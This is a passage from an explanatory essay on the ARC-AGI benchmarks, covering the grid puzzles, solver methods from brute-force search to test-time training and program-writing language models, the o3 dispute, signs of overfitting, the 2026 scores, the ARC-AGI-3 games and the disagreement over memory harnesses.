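Example 1          Example 2          Test

R . .    . . G     . . .    . . .     R R .    ? ? ?
R R . →  . G G     R . . →  . . G     . R . →  ? ? ?
. . .    . . .     R . R    G . G     . . R    ? ? ?
```

In both examples, the pattern flips from left to right and red turns green. The top row of the answer is therefore black, green, green. The middle row is black, green, black, and the bottom row is green, black, black.

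Real grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten colours. The solver has to choose the size of the answer and get every square right. Networks solved the RAVEN matrices without seeing the grid by comparing the answer options, but ARC-AGI puzzles have no options to compare. Random guessing has almost no chance of success, since even a 3-by-3 grid can be filled with ten colours in a billion ways. Chollet allowed three attempts at each answer, and the foundation now allows two.

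The rules in Chollet's examples include completing a symmetrical pattern, removing stray squares, and extending a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle. They assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as simple counting, basic geometry and the idea that objects hold together, and require no language or facts about the world. Children typically have Core Knowledge before the age of four.

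People can solve these puzzles without practice. *ARC Prize 2025*, the organisers' technical report on that year's contest (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), reports that two people who took the hidden part of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved, out of between two and ten who tried each one. The testers' average score was about 60%, so the selection rule doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every puzzle.

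### What Chollet claimed for the test

Chollet described ARC as, among other things, "a general artificial intelligence benchmark". He suggested that a program that matched people on it would represent "the ability to program an AI from demonstrations alone". After being shown a few examples, it would be able to do a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like fluid intelligence. As evidence, he noted that people's scores on similar tests predict how well they do at other mental tasks. But that relationship was found in people, and it didn't hold for Sanghi and Dowe's IQ program.

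Chollet was much more careful than Hofstadter had been about chess. He called his claims "highly speculative" and compared them to Newell's hopes in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broad abilities. He listed the test's unproven validity among its weaknesses and warned that the 1,000 puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. He planned public contests partly to find out, because he expected competitors to discover any shortcut soon.

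### Searching through hand-written operations

Chollet also sketched a possible solver. A programmer would write a small language of grid operations, and the solver would combine these operations into programs until it found some that turned every example input into the right output. He thought writing a language rich enough for this would itself be an important step towards general AI.

The first contest ran for three months in 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, as *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recounts. The winner, Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as "icecuber", showed that a fairly crude language could get a long way. His program worked roughly like this:

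1. Start with a library of 142 hand-written operations, such as flipping a grid, cutting out an object or changing a colour.
2. Apply every operation to the example inputs, then apply every operation to the results, and so on for up to about four steps.
3. Drop any sequence that leads to the same grids as an earlier one. There are about 407 million possible sequences of four operations, so this saves a great deal of work.
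4. Keep the sequences that best reproduce the example outputs, and apply them to the test grid.

In the small puzzle above, a flip alone leaves the pattern red, and a colour change alone leaves it facing the wrong way. A flip followed by a colour change reproduces both examples, so the program would apply those two operations to the test grid.

Wind's program solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, the best result in the contest. It was as narrow as Deep Blue, since it could only apply Wind's operations to grids. The organisers later found that 49% of the hidden puzzles had been solved by at least one entry in 2020, within a year of the test's release, and that the entries relied on this kind of brute-force search. The success of these narrow programs was one of the reasons for making ARC-AGI-2.

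Search does worse on the newer puzzles but still solves some. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a 2026 program with no neural network. It scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. Developers can study the public puzzles, so the score may overstate the program's ability. A version of the same method also rediscovered known equations from measurements in physics and biology, so the method is somewhat general, although the grid solver is not.

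### Generated puzzles and training at test time

Chollet wanted it to be impossible to buy a good score with training data, so he tried to choose puzzles that would be hard to mass-produce. Competitors mass-produced them anyway. The NVARC team, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of the chip company NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, describe the main steps in this approach, much of which came from an earlier team called the ARChitects:

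1. Take a small open language model, with up to 4 billion parameters (another word for a network's weights), and train it to write out answer grids as text. NVARC used 3.26 million practice samples, many of them from generated puzzles.
2. For each test puzzle, train the model again on that puzzle's own examples. One way is to hide one example, have the model predict it from the others, and repeat this with altered copies of the puzzle.
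3. Have the model produce candidate answers, and abandon any that become too improbable.
4. Flip and rotate the puzzle, check how probable the model finds each candidate in each view, and submit the ones that do best overall.

The second step, called test-time training, is a real form of learning. The hidden rule was new to both the model and its developers, so a correct answer meets Chollet's stricter standard for novelty. But the model needed millions of practice puzzles first, while people need none. The system was also narrow, because its developers had turned a general language model into a program for filling in grids. NVIDIA announced the win as a breakthrough in "AGI-style reasoning" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), but a 24% score from a specialised grid solver gives little support to that claim.

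Nguyen and Trinh tested whether more generated puzzles would help. They wrote software that produced 12,000 distinct rules and 95,993 puzzles, and rejected any puzzle that one of 12 simple shortcut programs could solve. They then trained NVARC's published model further. Training on 1,920 real ARC puzzles raised its average score on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard from 28.96% to 31.72%, and better use of the contest computer raised it to 33.06%. No version trained on their generated puzzles beat the one trained only on real puzzles.

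One possible reason is that the generated puzzles didn't look much like ARC's. Their input and output grids had the same dimensions in only 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the public ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles. If that is the reason, the model's gains were specific to the test, because they came from familiarity with the kind of puzzle ARC's designers like to write. But NVARC's model had already trained on millions of samples, so it may have had little left to learn from more.

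### Very small networks

A language model isn't necessary either. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, less than a five-hundredth of the number in NVARC's model, and learned only from ARC-style puzzles. It works by repeatedly correcting its own answer:

1. Start with the puzzle, a first guess at the answer and a set of numbers that serves as a scratchpad.
2. Update the scratchpad several times, each time using the puzzle, the current answer and the scratchpad itself.
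3. Use the scratchpad to revise the answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 16 times.

The Tiny Recursive Model, which can't read a sentence, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. When used directly in 2024, GPT-4o scored only about 5% on ARC-AGI-1, even though it could write essays and computer code.

Other developers have had similar results. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treated each grid as a picture and trained an image-processing network on ARC data alone. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network in an hour and a half on one graphics card. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, uses the least training data of the three. It trains only on the puzzle it is solving, starting from random weights each time.

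| Network | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC (76,000 parameters) | 20% | 4% |
| Vakde's network | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model (7 million parameters) | 45% | 8% |
| Hu and colleagues' network | 60.4% | – |

All of these systems are narrow. Hu and colleagues point out that the best of them comes close to the average person on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde suggests this is possible because every concept that the public test puzzles require already appears somewhere in the training puzzles. The rules in the test puzzles are new combinations of those concepts.

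CompressARC is an awkward case for Chollet's definition of intelligence because it learns grid puzzles fairly efficiently by his standard but can't do anything else. It spends about 20 minutes on a puzzle and learns from only a few examples, so it has very little experience, though its design builds in some assumptions about grids, which count as priors.

### Language models that write and test programs

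In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reported raising GPT-4o's score on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles substantially, to about 50%. He had the model write many short Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. Wind's search used the same idea, but it tried an exhaustive list of combinations from a library of operations, while GPT-4o generated likely programs in a general programming language.

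A program that fits every example can still be wrong. In the small puzzle above, one program might flip the grid and turn red squares green, while another flips it and turns squares of any colour green. Both fit the two examples, but they would give different answers if the test grid contained a blue square, so at least one would be wrong.

Later systems added a loop in which the model writes candidate programs, the software runs them on the examples, and the model then sees the errors and tries to fix the best candidates. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that Jeremy Berman's version, in which the model writes its rules in English instead of Python, scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 with xAI's Grok 4. Eric Pang's version, which builds a library of useful Python functions as it goes, scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1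 and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

The company Poetiq used a similar loop to raise the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, when someone objected that the method was specific to ARC, Poetiq agreed that the solver was specialised but said the larger system behind it was for general use.

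Whether such a system is narrow depends on which part one looks at. Gemini 3 Pro could do many other things, and it scored 31% by itself. A harness that Poetiq had built for this kind of puzzle added the other 23 points. This gain shows that the model had more of the relevant ability than its first score suggested, but needed the harness to organise the work.

### The dispute over o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a general language model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that the public had not seen. When o3 made six attempts at each puzzle and chose its answers from them, it scored 75.7% at an estimated cost of about $20 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%. At the same rate, the larger run would have cost about $3,400 a puzzle. ARC Prize later raised its cost estimates roughly tenfold.

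OpenAI had trained the version it submitted on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, because Chollet had published those puzzles for developers to use, but some critics considered it unfair, since people don't need the practice. Nobody published a score for the same model without that training, so how much it helped is unknown.

Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud raised a more fundamental objection in a 2025 paper subtitled *OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI*. They argued that a system can solve ARC puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations, because it can check each combination against the examples before committing to an answer. Most problems outside the test don't allow this. A doctor can't try a thousand treatments on a patient and then pick the one that worked, and a manager doesn't start with a list of the operations that will make up a solution. Pfister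 and Jud concluded that o3's method could not be a basis for general intelligence, however well it did on ARC.

This describes Wind's program well. It may not describe o3, because OpenAI hadn't published how the model worked. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning. The argument also doesn't show that o3 was narrow, since a model can fall well short of general intelligence and still be far broader than a chess program. OpenAI reported record scores in mathematics and programming at the same time, without building a separate system for each.

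Chollet took roughly this view. He called o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but said it wasn't AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He predicted that its score might fall below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with heavy computing. The o3 model that OpenAI released the following April was a different version that used less computing. At its medium setting, it scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. A model could therefore solve more than half of the original puzzles and almost none of the harder ones in the same format, though the version tested in December might have scored differently.

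### Signs of overfitting in 2025

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues argue that by 2025 keeping the test set hidden no longer prevented overfitting. They saw overfitting in the reasoning of another Google model, Gemini 3 Deep Think.

ARC Prize tests language models by sending them the grids as lists of digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. While working on a puzzle, Gemini 3 wrote, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's own displays use the same colours for those digits. The prompt didn't include this colour code, so the model must have learned it from ARC material in its training data and recognised the format.

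Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC puzzles were well represented in what the model had learned. If the public and hidden puzzles are similar enough, thorough practice on the public ones also prepares a model for the hidden ones, even if no hidden puzzle leaks. They believed this was happening with both versions of the test, but couldn't tell whether it was deliberate or how much it raised the scores.

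That caution is justified, because knowing that 3 means green doesn't solve a puzzle, and ARC had been on the public internet for six years, so any training set built from web pages would probably include it. The quotation is strong evidence that Gemini 3 was familiar with the test, but it doesn't tell us much about how many points this was worth. Even so, familiarity is itself a problem for a test whose creator wanted it to be "a game for which it is not possible to practice in advance".

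Chollet and colleagues linked this to a wider limit on the models of 2025. They thought these models could reliably do a task if their training covered the subject and the result could be checked automatically. ARC now met both conditions. They thought the main obstacle to a high score on ARC-AGI-2 was now the specialised engineering required, but that reaching such a score as cheaply as a person would still take new ideas.

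### The scores at the end of 2026

The forecast about engineering was right. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified on ARC-AGI-2 without a special harness was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025). Less than a year later, several general models scored above 90%. The table gives a selection from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores up to 20 November 2026.

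| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-27B | 87.5% | 42.4% |
| Reflection Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 23.5% |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 53.5% | 10.3% |

ARC-AGI-1 is saturated. Ten models in the full list score exactly 98.5%, so the test can't separate them. ARC-AGI-2 is nearly saturated too. The leading models are not narrow systems, since people also use them for programming, mathematics and ordinary conversation.

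Commercial models can't enter the contest because entries must run without an internet connection. Each entry has 12 hours on a computer with four modest graphics cards to solve 240 hidden puzzles, an average of three minutes per puzzle. The final contest scores come from 120 puzzles that never leave the organisers' control. Commercial models are tested on a different hidden set, called semi-private because ARC Prize has to send the puzzles over the internet to the companies' computers, where they could leak.

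Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25% on those fully private puzzles, and four teams passed ARC Prize's 85% target. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results of 4 December, compares Chen's score with the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. Leaked answers can't explain Chen's result, although practice on similar puzzles still could. The report doesn't describe how Chen's system works, so we can't tell from it whether the system was narrow.

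*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another top entry, which scored 87.22% on the semi-private puzzles used for the public leaderboard. The system runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open general model from Alibaba, inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. Several copies of the agent work on a puzzle separately, writing and testing programs in their own workspaces. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder also entered the same model in the contest for ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's newer set of games, so neither the model nor the agent software was specific to grid puzzles.

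Even so, the system needed a lot of tailoring to the contest. Nguyen and Trinh used the same model, also with a tool for checking programs, and scored only 56.67%, about 30 points lower. Frieder attributes the high score to many design and training choices, none decisive on its own. One of the submissions used weights further trained with reinforcement learning.

Both teams also had to shrink the model to fit the contest computer. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next consists largely of "experts", parts of the network that each handle only some of the input, with 512 in each layer. Nguyen and Trinh cut these to 296, partly by measuring which ones the model used on ARC training puzzles and which it needed for writing programs. This is a sensible way to save memory, but it may remove abilities that the puzzles don't require. A contest entry built from a general model can therefore be narrower than the original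 model, and its ARC score wouldn't show the loss.

The 2026 contest also had a clearly narrow success. According to Faisal, a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is higher than Beam 1.0 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, two general models from the same year that can do far more, and higher than any contest entry in 2025. In the middle of the ranking, an ARC-AGI-2 score is therefore very weak evidence of how broad a system's abilities are.

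At high scores, ARC-AGI has been a better test of general ability than chess was. The best scores from clearly narrow systems appear to be about 60% on ARC-AGI-1 and 36% on ARC-AGI-2, well below those of the leading general models. This is some evidence that a very high score on ARC-AGI-2 is hard to reach without broad abilities. It isn't proof, because Chen's system might turn out to be narrow, and narrow networks improved from 8% to 36% on ARC-AGI-2 in about a year.

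Another limitation, which Chollet identified in 2019, is that an ARC puzzle supplies all its examples at the start, whereas people usually solve problems by trying something, seeing what happens and trying again. He suggested letting the solver ask for new examples and measuring how much feedback it needed to get the rule right. ARC-AGI-3 adopts the idea of learning by interaction, but uses games instead of grid puzzles.

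## The ARC-AGI-3 games

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for leading AI models. Less than six months later, a general model scored 99.9%. Part of that rise came from better models and the rest from letting the models remember their own reasoning. How to report this was settled only after a dispute between OpenAI and ARC Prize.

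### What the player sees

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the test, describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action at a time. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo or click on a cell. AI models receive the grid as text. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help as they do in Atari games.

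One of the public games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, clicking certain cells lengthens, shortens or rotates coloured parts. The games have codes for names, such as tu93 and s5i5, because a descriptive name might give away the goal.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and the later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers assumed only Core Knowledge, as in the grid puzzles, and avoided letters, numbers, pictures of everyday objects and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, they tested whether a single program could solve both with no more than half the combined length of two separate programs. They also had software play at random and aimed for it to beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, although they allowed some first levels to be easier.

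Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and the last 55 are fully private, for the annual contest. ARC Prize made the hidden games unlike the public ones to prevent the kind of overfitting it suspected on the grid puzzles.

### Scoring by the number of actions

In keeping with Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, the score depends on how many actions the player needs. The basic formula for a level is

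**(human actions ÷ AI actions)²**

Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 20 and 30 actions. The human figure is the median, 14. An AI system that takes 14 actions scores 100%, and one that takes 28 scores (14/28)², or 25%. Without the squaring, the slower system would get 50%, which ARC Prize thought rewarded trial and error too much. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

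A full test of a leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize stops a run when a level has taken five times the human median, here 70 actions. The lowest score for a finished level is therefore (1/5)², or 4%. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights are 1 to 6 and total 21, so a system that finishes the first three levels at human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 29%.

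Accounts of the human figure differ because ARC Prize changed it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that at launch it was the second-best result among about ten first-time players. In the example above, that would be 10 actions, and the system that took 28 would score about 13%. In April ARC Prize switched to the median of the people who finished the level. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that on at least one level, an early choice made without the relevant information could make the lowest action count impossible to reach, so a lucky player could set a standard that others had no fair chance of matching. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a single level from 100% to 115%, so one slow level no longer rules out a perfect score. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

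The human score of 100% means that each game can be solved by some people, but a typical person would score much lower. About ten members of the public tried each game once, at a test centre in San Francisco, and ARC Prize kept a game if at least two of them solved all of it. On the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten players solved the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48%.

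The forum user momom2 objected that the scoring guarantees people a high score and penalizes anything below it, making it close to a pass-or-fail test. That is a fair criticism of the comparison in the launch announcement, but it doesn't explain the models' low scores. Under the launch rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, GPT-5.4 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 0.25% and Grok 4.20 zero. Under the April rule, Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the four, 0.5%. A model that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would have scored 4%, so Opus 4.6 must have failed levels worth at least seven-eighths of the marks.

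### The Duke harness and the policy that followed

Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games. A team at Duke University built one that let a model run Python code to search its record of earlier frames and actions. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the full record of a long game exceeds what a model can take in at once. With this harness, a model solved all three games in about as many actions as people needed.

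ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public games, which the researchers had not seen. On a version of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

ARC Prize concluded that the model could perceive the games well enough through the text interface, which clearly follows from the 97.1%. It also concluded that a harness's success on games its makers have seen doesn't carry over to new ones, but these two results are poor evidence for that. Although The Decoder described tr87 as a known game, it was not one of the three the researchers had worked on. The harness had therefore carried over to one unfamiliar game and failed on another. People had also found bp35 much harder, with 2 of 14 solving it compared with 6 of 12 for tr87.

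ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt, which began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and no tools or special harness. It also barred scores on public games from its official leaderboard. It reasoned that a score achieved using a harness with strategies for these games would measure the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness. Chollet made the same point by comparing AI systems with the human testers, who started with no knowledge of the games and needed no hand-built help. Developers could still report results with harnesses on a separate community leaderboard, and ARC Prize expected the most general of their ideas to be built into the models eventually, as step-by-step reasoning had been.

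The official test still needed software to send the frames and keep a record of the game. That software was also a harness, and its settings mattered a great deal.

### Two memory settings

Official scores stayed low for three months. In May, ARC Prize examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which had scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the analysis found patterns of faulty reasoning. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that the best verified score at the end of June was still 1.5%, by Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later.

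OpenAI's staff were puzzled by their model's result, because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to two features of the official harness:

- After every action, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past actions and the brief notes in its replies, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work the game out afresh each time.
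- When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. At one character per cell, that is room for no more than 42 frames.

OpenAI changed both. It kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and it used compaction instead of dropping old material, so the model summarises a long record and continues from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding software already used both settings.

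A low score is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if a model with that ability would have scored higher under the same conditions. A person who forgot all their reasoning after every action would probably do badly at these games too. ARC Prize's analysis in May may therefore have partly described the effects of forgetting. OpenAI's researchers had also seen the model dwell on each action and make little progress, which at first looked to them like poor reasoning.

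A result on launch day had hinted at this. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the company's harness got 36.08% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.6, which had officially scored 0.25%. In the harness, one copy of the model directs others, which play the game and send back short summaries. The comparison isn't exact, because Symbolica had practised on the three preview games and the official score came from the hidden games. But the model finished 113 of 182 levels, which would be surprising if it had almost no ability to learn a new game.

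### The reply from ARC Prize

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded by dividing harnesses into two kinds. Those "custom-made to solve the benchmark", or containing knowledge of its format, remained off limits. General settings that a company offers to all its customers, and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3, were acceptable. He admitted that this created "a potential parity issue", because different companies' models would run under different settings, but thought it tolerable if everyone reported the settings and the cost. (The claim in The Decoder's headline doesn't hold up well, since OpenAI's 38.3% is for the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% is for the hidden ones.)

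ARC Prize now reports two results, one from each of two harnesses. Its testing policy defines the standard harness as a minimal interface, the same for every company, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses memory features built by the model's developer, such as retained reasoning and compaction.

The difference was large for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", the model scored 96.7% with the adapter.

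With the standard harness, the same setting gave 35.2%, twice the 17.5% the model got with low reasoning. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. If so, a little private reasoning lowered the score because the model relied on reasoning that the harness did not keep.

In the adapter run with the most reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. Astra's notes show part of how it played efficiently. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", to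 keep track of rules, positions and plans.

The measure excludes the cost of reasoning. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

By November, models from three companies had scored above 97% with an adapter. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's results page with figures Faisal reports.

| Model | Released or tested | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
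|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Other models released that autumn remained far behind. ARC Prize lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles but 2.6% on the games, and a DeepSeek model at 78.1% on the grid puzzles and 5.8% on the games. Skill at the grid puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee skill at the games, although the test setup may also have lowered some of these scores.

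### A crutch or a missing memory

ARC Prize still defends the standard harness. The harness gives a model all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed by deciding for itself what to write down. The harness also lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions. OpenAI believes that no benchmark measures a model by itself, because the settings always affect the result, and that the most informative settings are the ones customers use.

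OpenAI has the stronger argument about whether the extra points were real. Its adapter contains no information about the games or strategy for playing them, and it is useful for any long task, so the gain is not test-specific in the way that a gain from stored answers would be. The human testers also kept their memories from one action to the next, so the adapter makes the conditions for people and models more alike.

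But the standard score also measures a useful skill, because a model that leaves good notes can resume a job after losing its working memory. Claude Fable 5.2 did this better than GPT-6.2, although GPT-6.2 scored slightly higher with the adapter. An adapter also makes a result harder to inspect, because it carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize can't see.

The harness accounts for only part of the rise. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different harnesses. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. TNW calls this an enormous jump, and it must have come from changes to the model.

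It is less clear which changes led to the improvement. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that a developer could train a model on large numbers of generated games that resemble these ones. ARC Prize can hide its own games, and it bars companies from keeping the ones it sends them, but it doesn't control how they train their models. Some of the improvement could therefore come from practice on similar games, although the hidden games were meant to make such practice less useful. No one has published evidence of how much of this practice took place.

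### Public games and the contest

Several developers reported perfect or nearly perfect scores before GPT-6 came out, but these were on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho at 100% and another, Retrodict, at 99.9%. Retrodict makes the model check each rule it proposes against the recorded history of the game before taking more actions. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. The 100% was presumably also on the public games, since outside developers don't have the hidden ones, but the 30% matches the model's official score on the hidden games.

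These systems may be good at learning new games, but the scores can't establish that. To make this point, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human actions. It is a lookup table, like the one that passed the teacher's calendar quiz. The relative difficulty of the public and hidden games is also in doubt. The paper calls the public games "materially easier," while ARC Prize's current testing policy calls them harder than the semi-private set. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's account.

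The contest gives better evidence about harnesses, because its final scores come from hidden games. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56%. Entries ran offline, as in the grid-puzzle contest. According to ARC Prize, the entry that won Tufa a prize halfway through the contest used Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open language model, which played by writing and running Python code. When the record of the game grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest messages. The team reported that its handmade tools for the games lowered the score, and that better general models and seeing the board as a picture raised it.

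Frieder's entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, also used a fairly general harness. The agent takes a few actions at a time to test its ideas about a game. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code to files, which remain available after the older record is gone. Frieder did not train the model on the test games.

A much narrower system won an earlier contest, a preview with three public and three hidden games that ARC Prize held in the summer of 2025. The system, also from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% using a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture and then tried those. This is closer to systematic guessing than to working out the rules, and a score that counts actions penalises it. Where the methods are public, all the high scores on hidden games have come from general language models, so narrow systems have so far done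 less well on ARC-AGI-3 than they did on the grid puzzles.

### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

OpenAI announced the start of the AGI era because GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch, before any machine had succeeded, that a top score would not be proof of AGI. Chollet argued then that a true AGI would eventually solve ARC-AGI-3, since ordinary people can, but that a system that solves it is not necessarily an AGI. ARC Prize also cites the content of the test. The games have a narrow format, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite end. Most work outside a game has none of these features.

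Another set of tests gave some support to this caution. Despite its 55-point jump on the games, GPT-6 Astra got the same score as the model it replaced, 61, on an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, according to TNW. Astra did better on some of the individual tests and worse on others.

ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to release it in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that can't be solved without new ideas. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. ARC Prize plans a new version roughly every year and says it designs each one around what current AI still can't do, so Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's objection to tests chosen because machines fail them applies here too. Invention will also be harder to score than a game, because software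 can detect that a player has finished a level, but someone has to judge whether an idea is new and good.

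## Why new benchmarks attract optimisation

Systems have reached high scores on each new ARC-AGI test sooner than on the one before. It took about five years for a system to score 87.5% on the first set of grid puzzles, less than two years for one to pass 90% on the second, and six months to reach 99.9% on the games. Better general models explain much of this, but more people also had something to gain from a high score each time a new version came out.

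### Who gains from a higher score

A company can use a benchmark score to compare its language model with rivals' models in a single number. Chollet and colleagues mention a common complaint that this gives companies a reason to "benchmark maximize", raising scores for marketing in ways that don't help in real use. Researchers benefit too, because a record score is easy to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that benchmarks heavily influence research directions and funding.

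Benchmark makers have their own interests. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at the research group Epoch AI, said on its podcast that if every other benchmark were saturated, the premium on having the only unsaturated one "would be huge". A benchmark maker therefore wants a hard test, but also wants leading companies to use it, and those companies are the most able to saturate it.

Fitting the test is often the easiest way to raise the score because a benchmark gives quick feedback. A developer can find out within a day whether a change raised a model's score, but has no comparable way to check whether it made the model more intelligent. Chollet and colleagues set two conditions for reliable automation, an automatic check and training that covers the subject. A benchmark's scoring rule provides the check. The training costs money, and publicity attracts people willing to pay for it.

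### Prize money and entries

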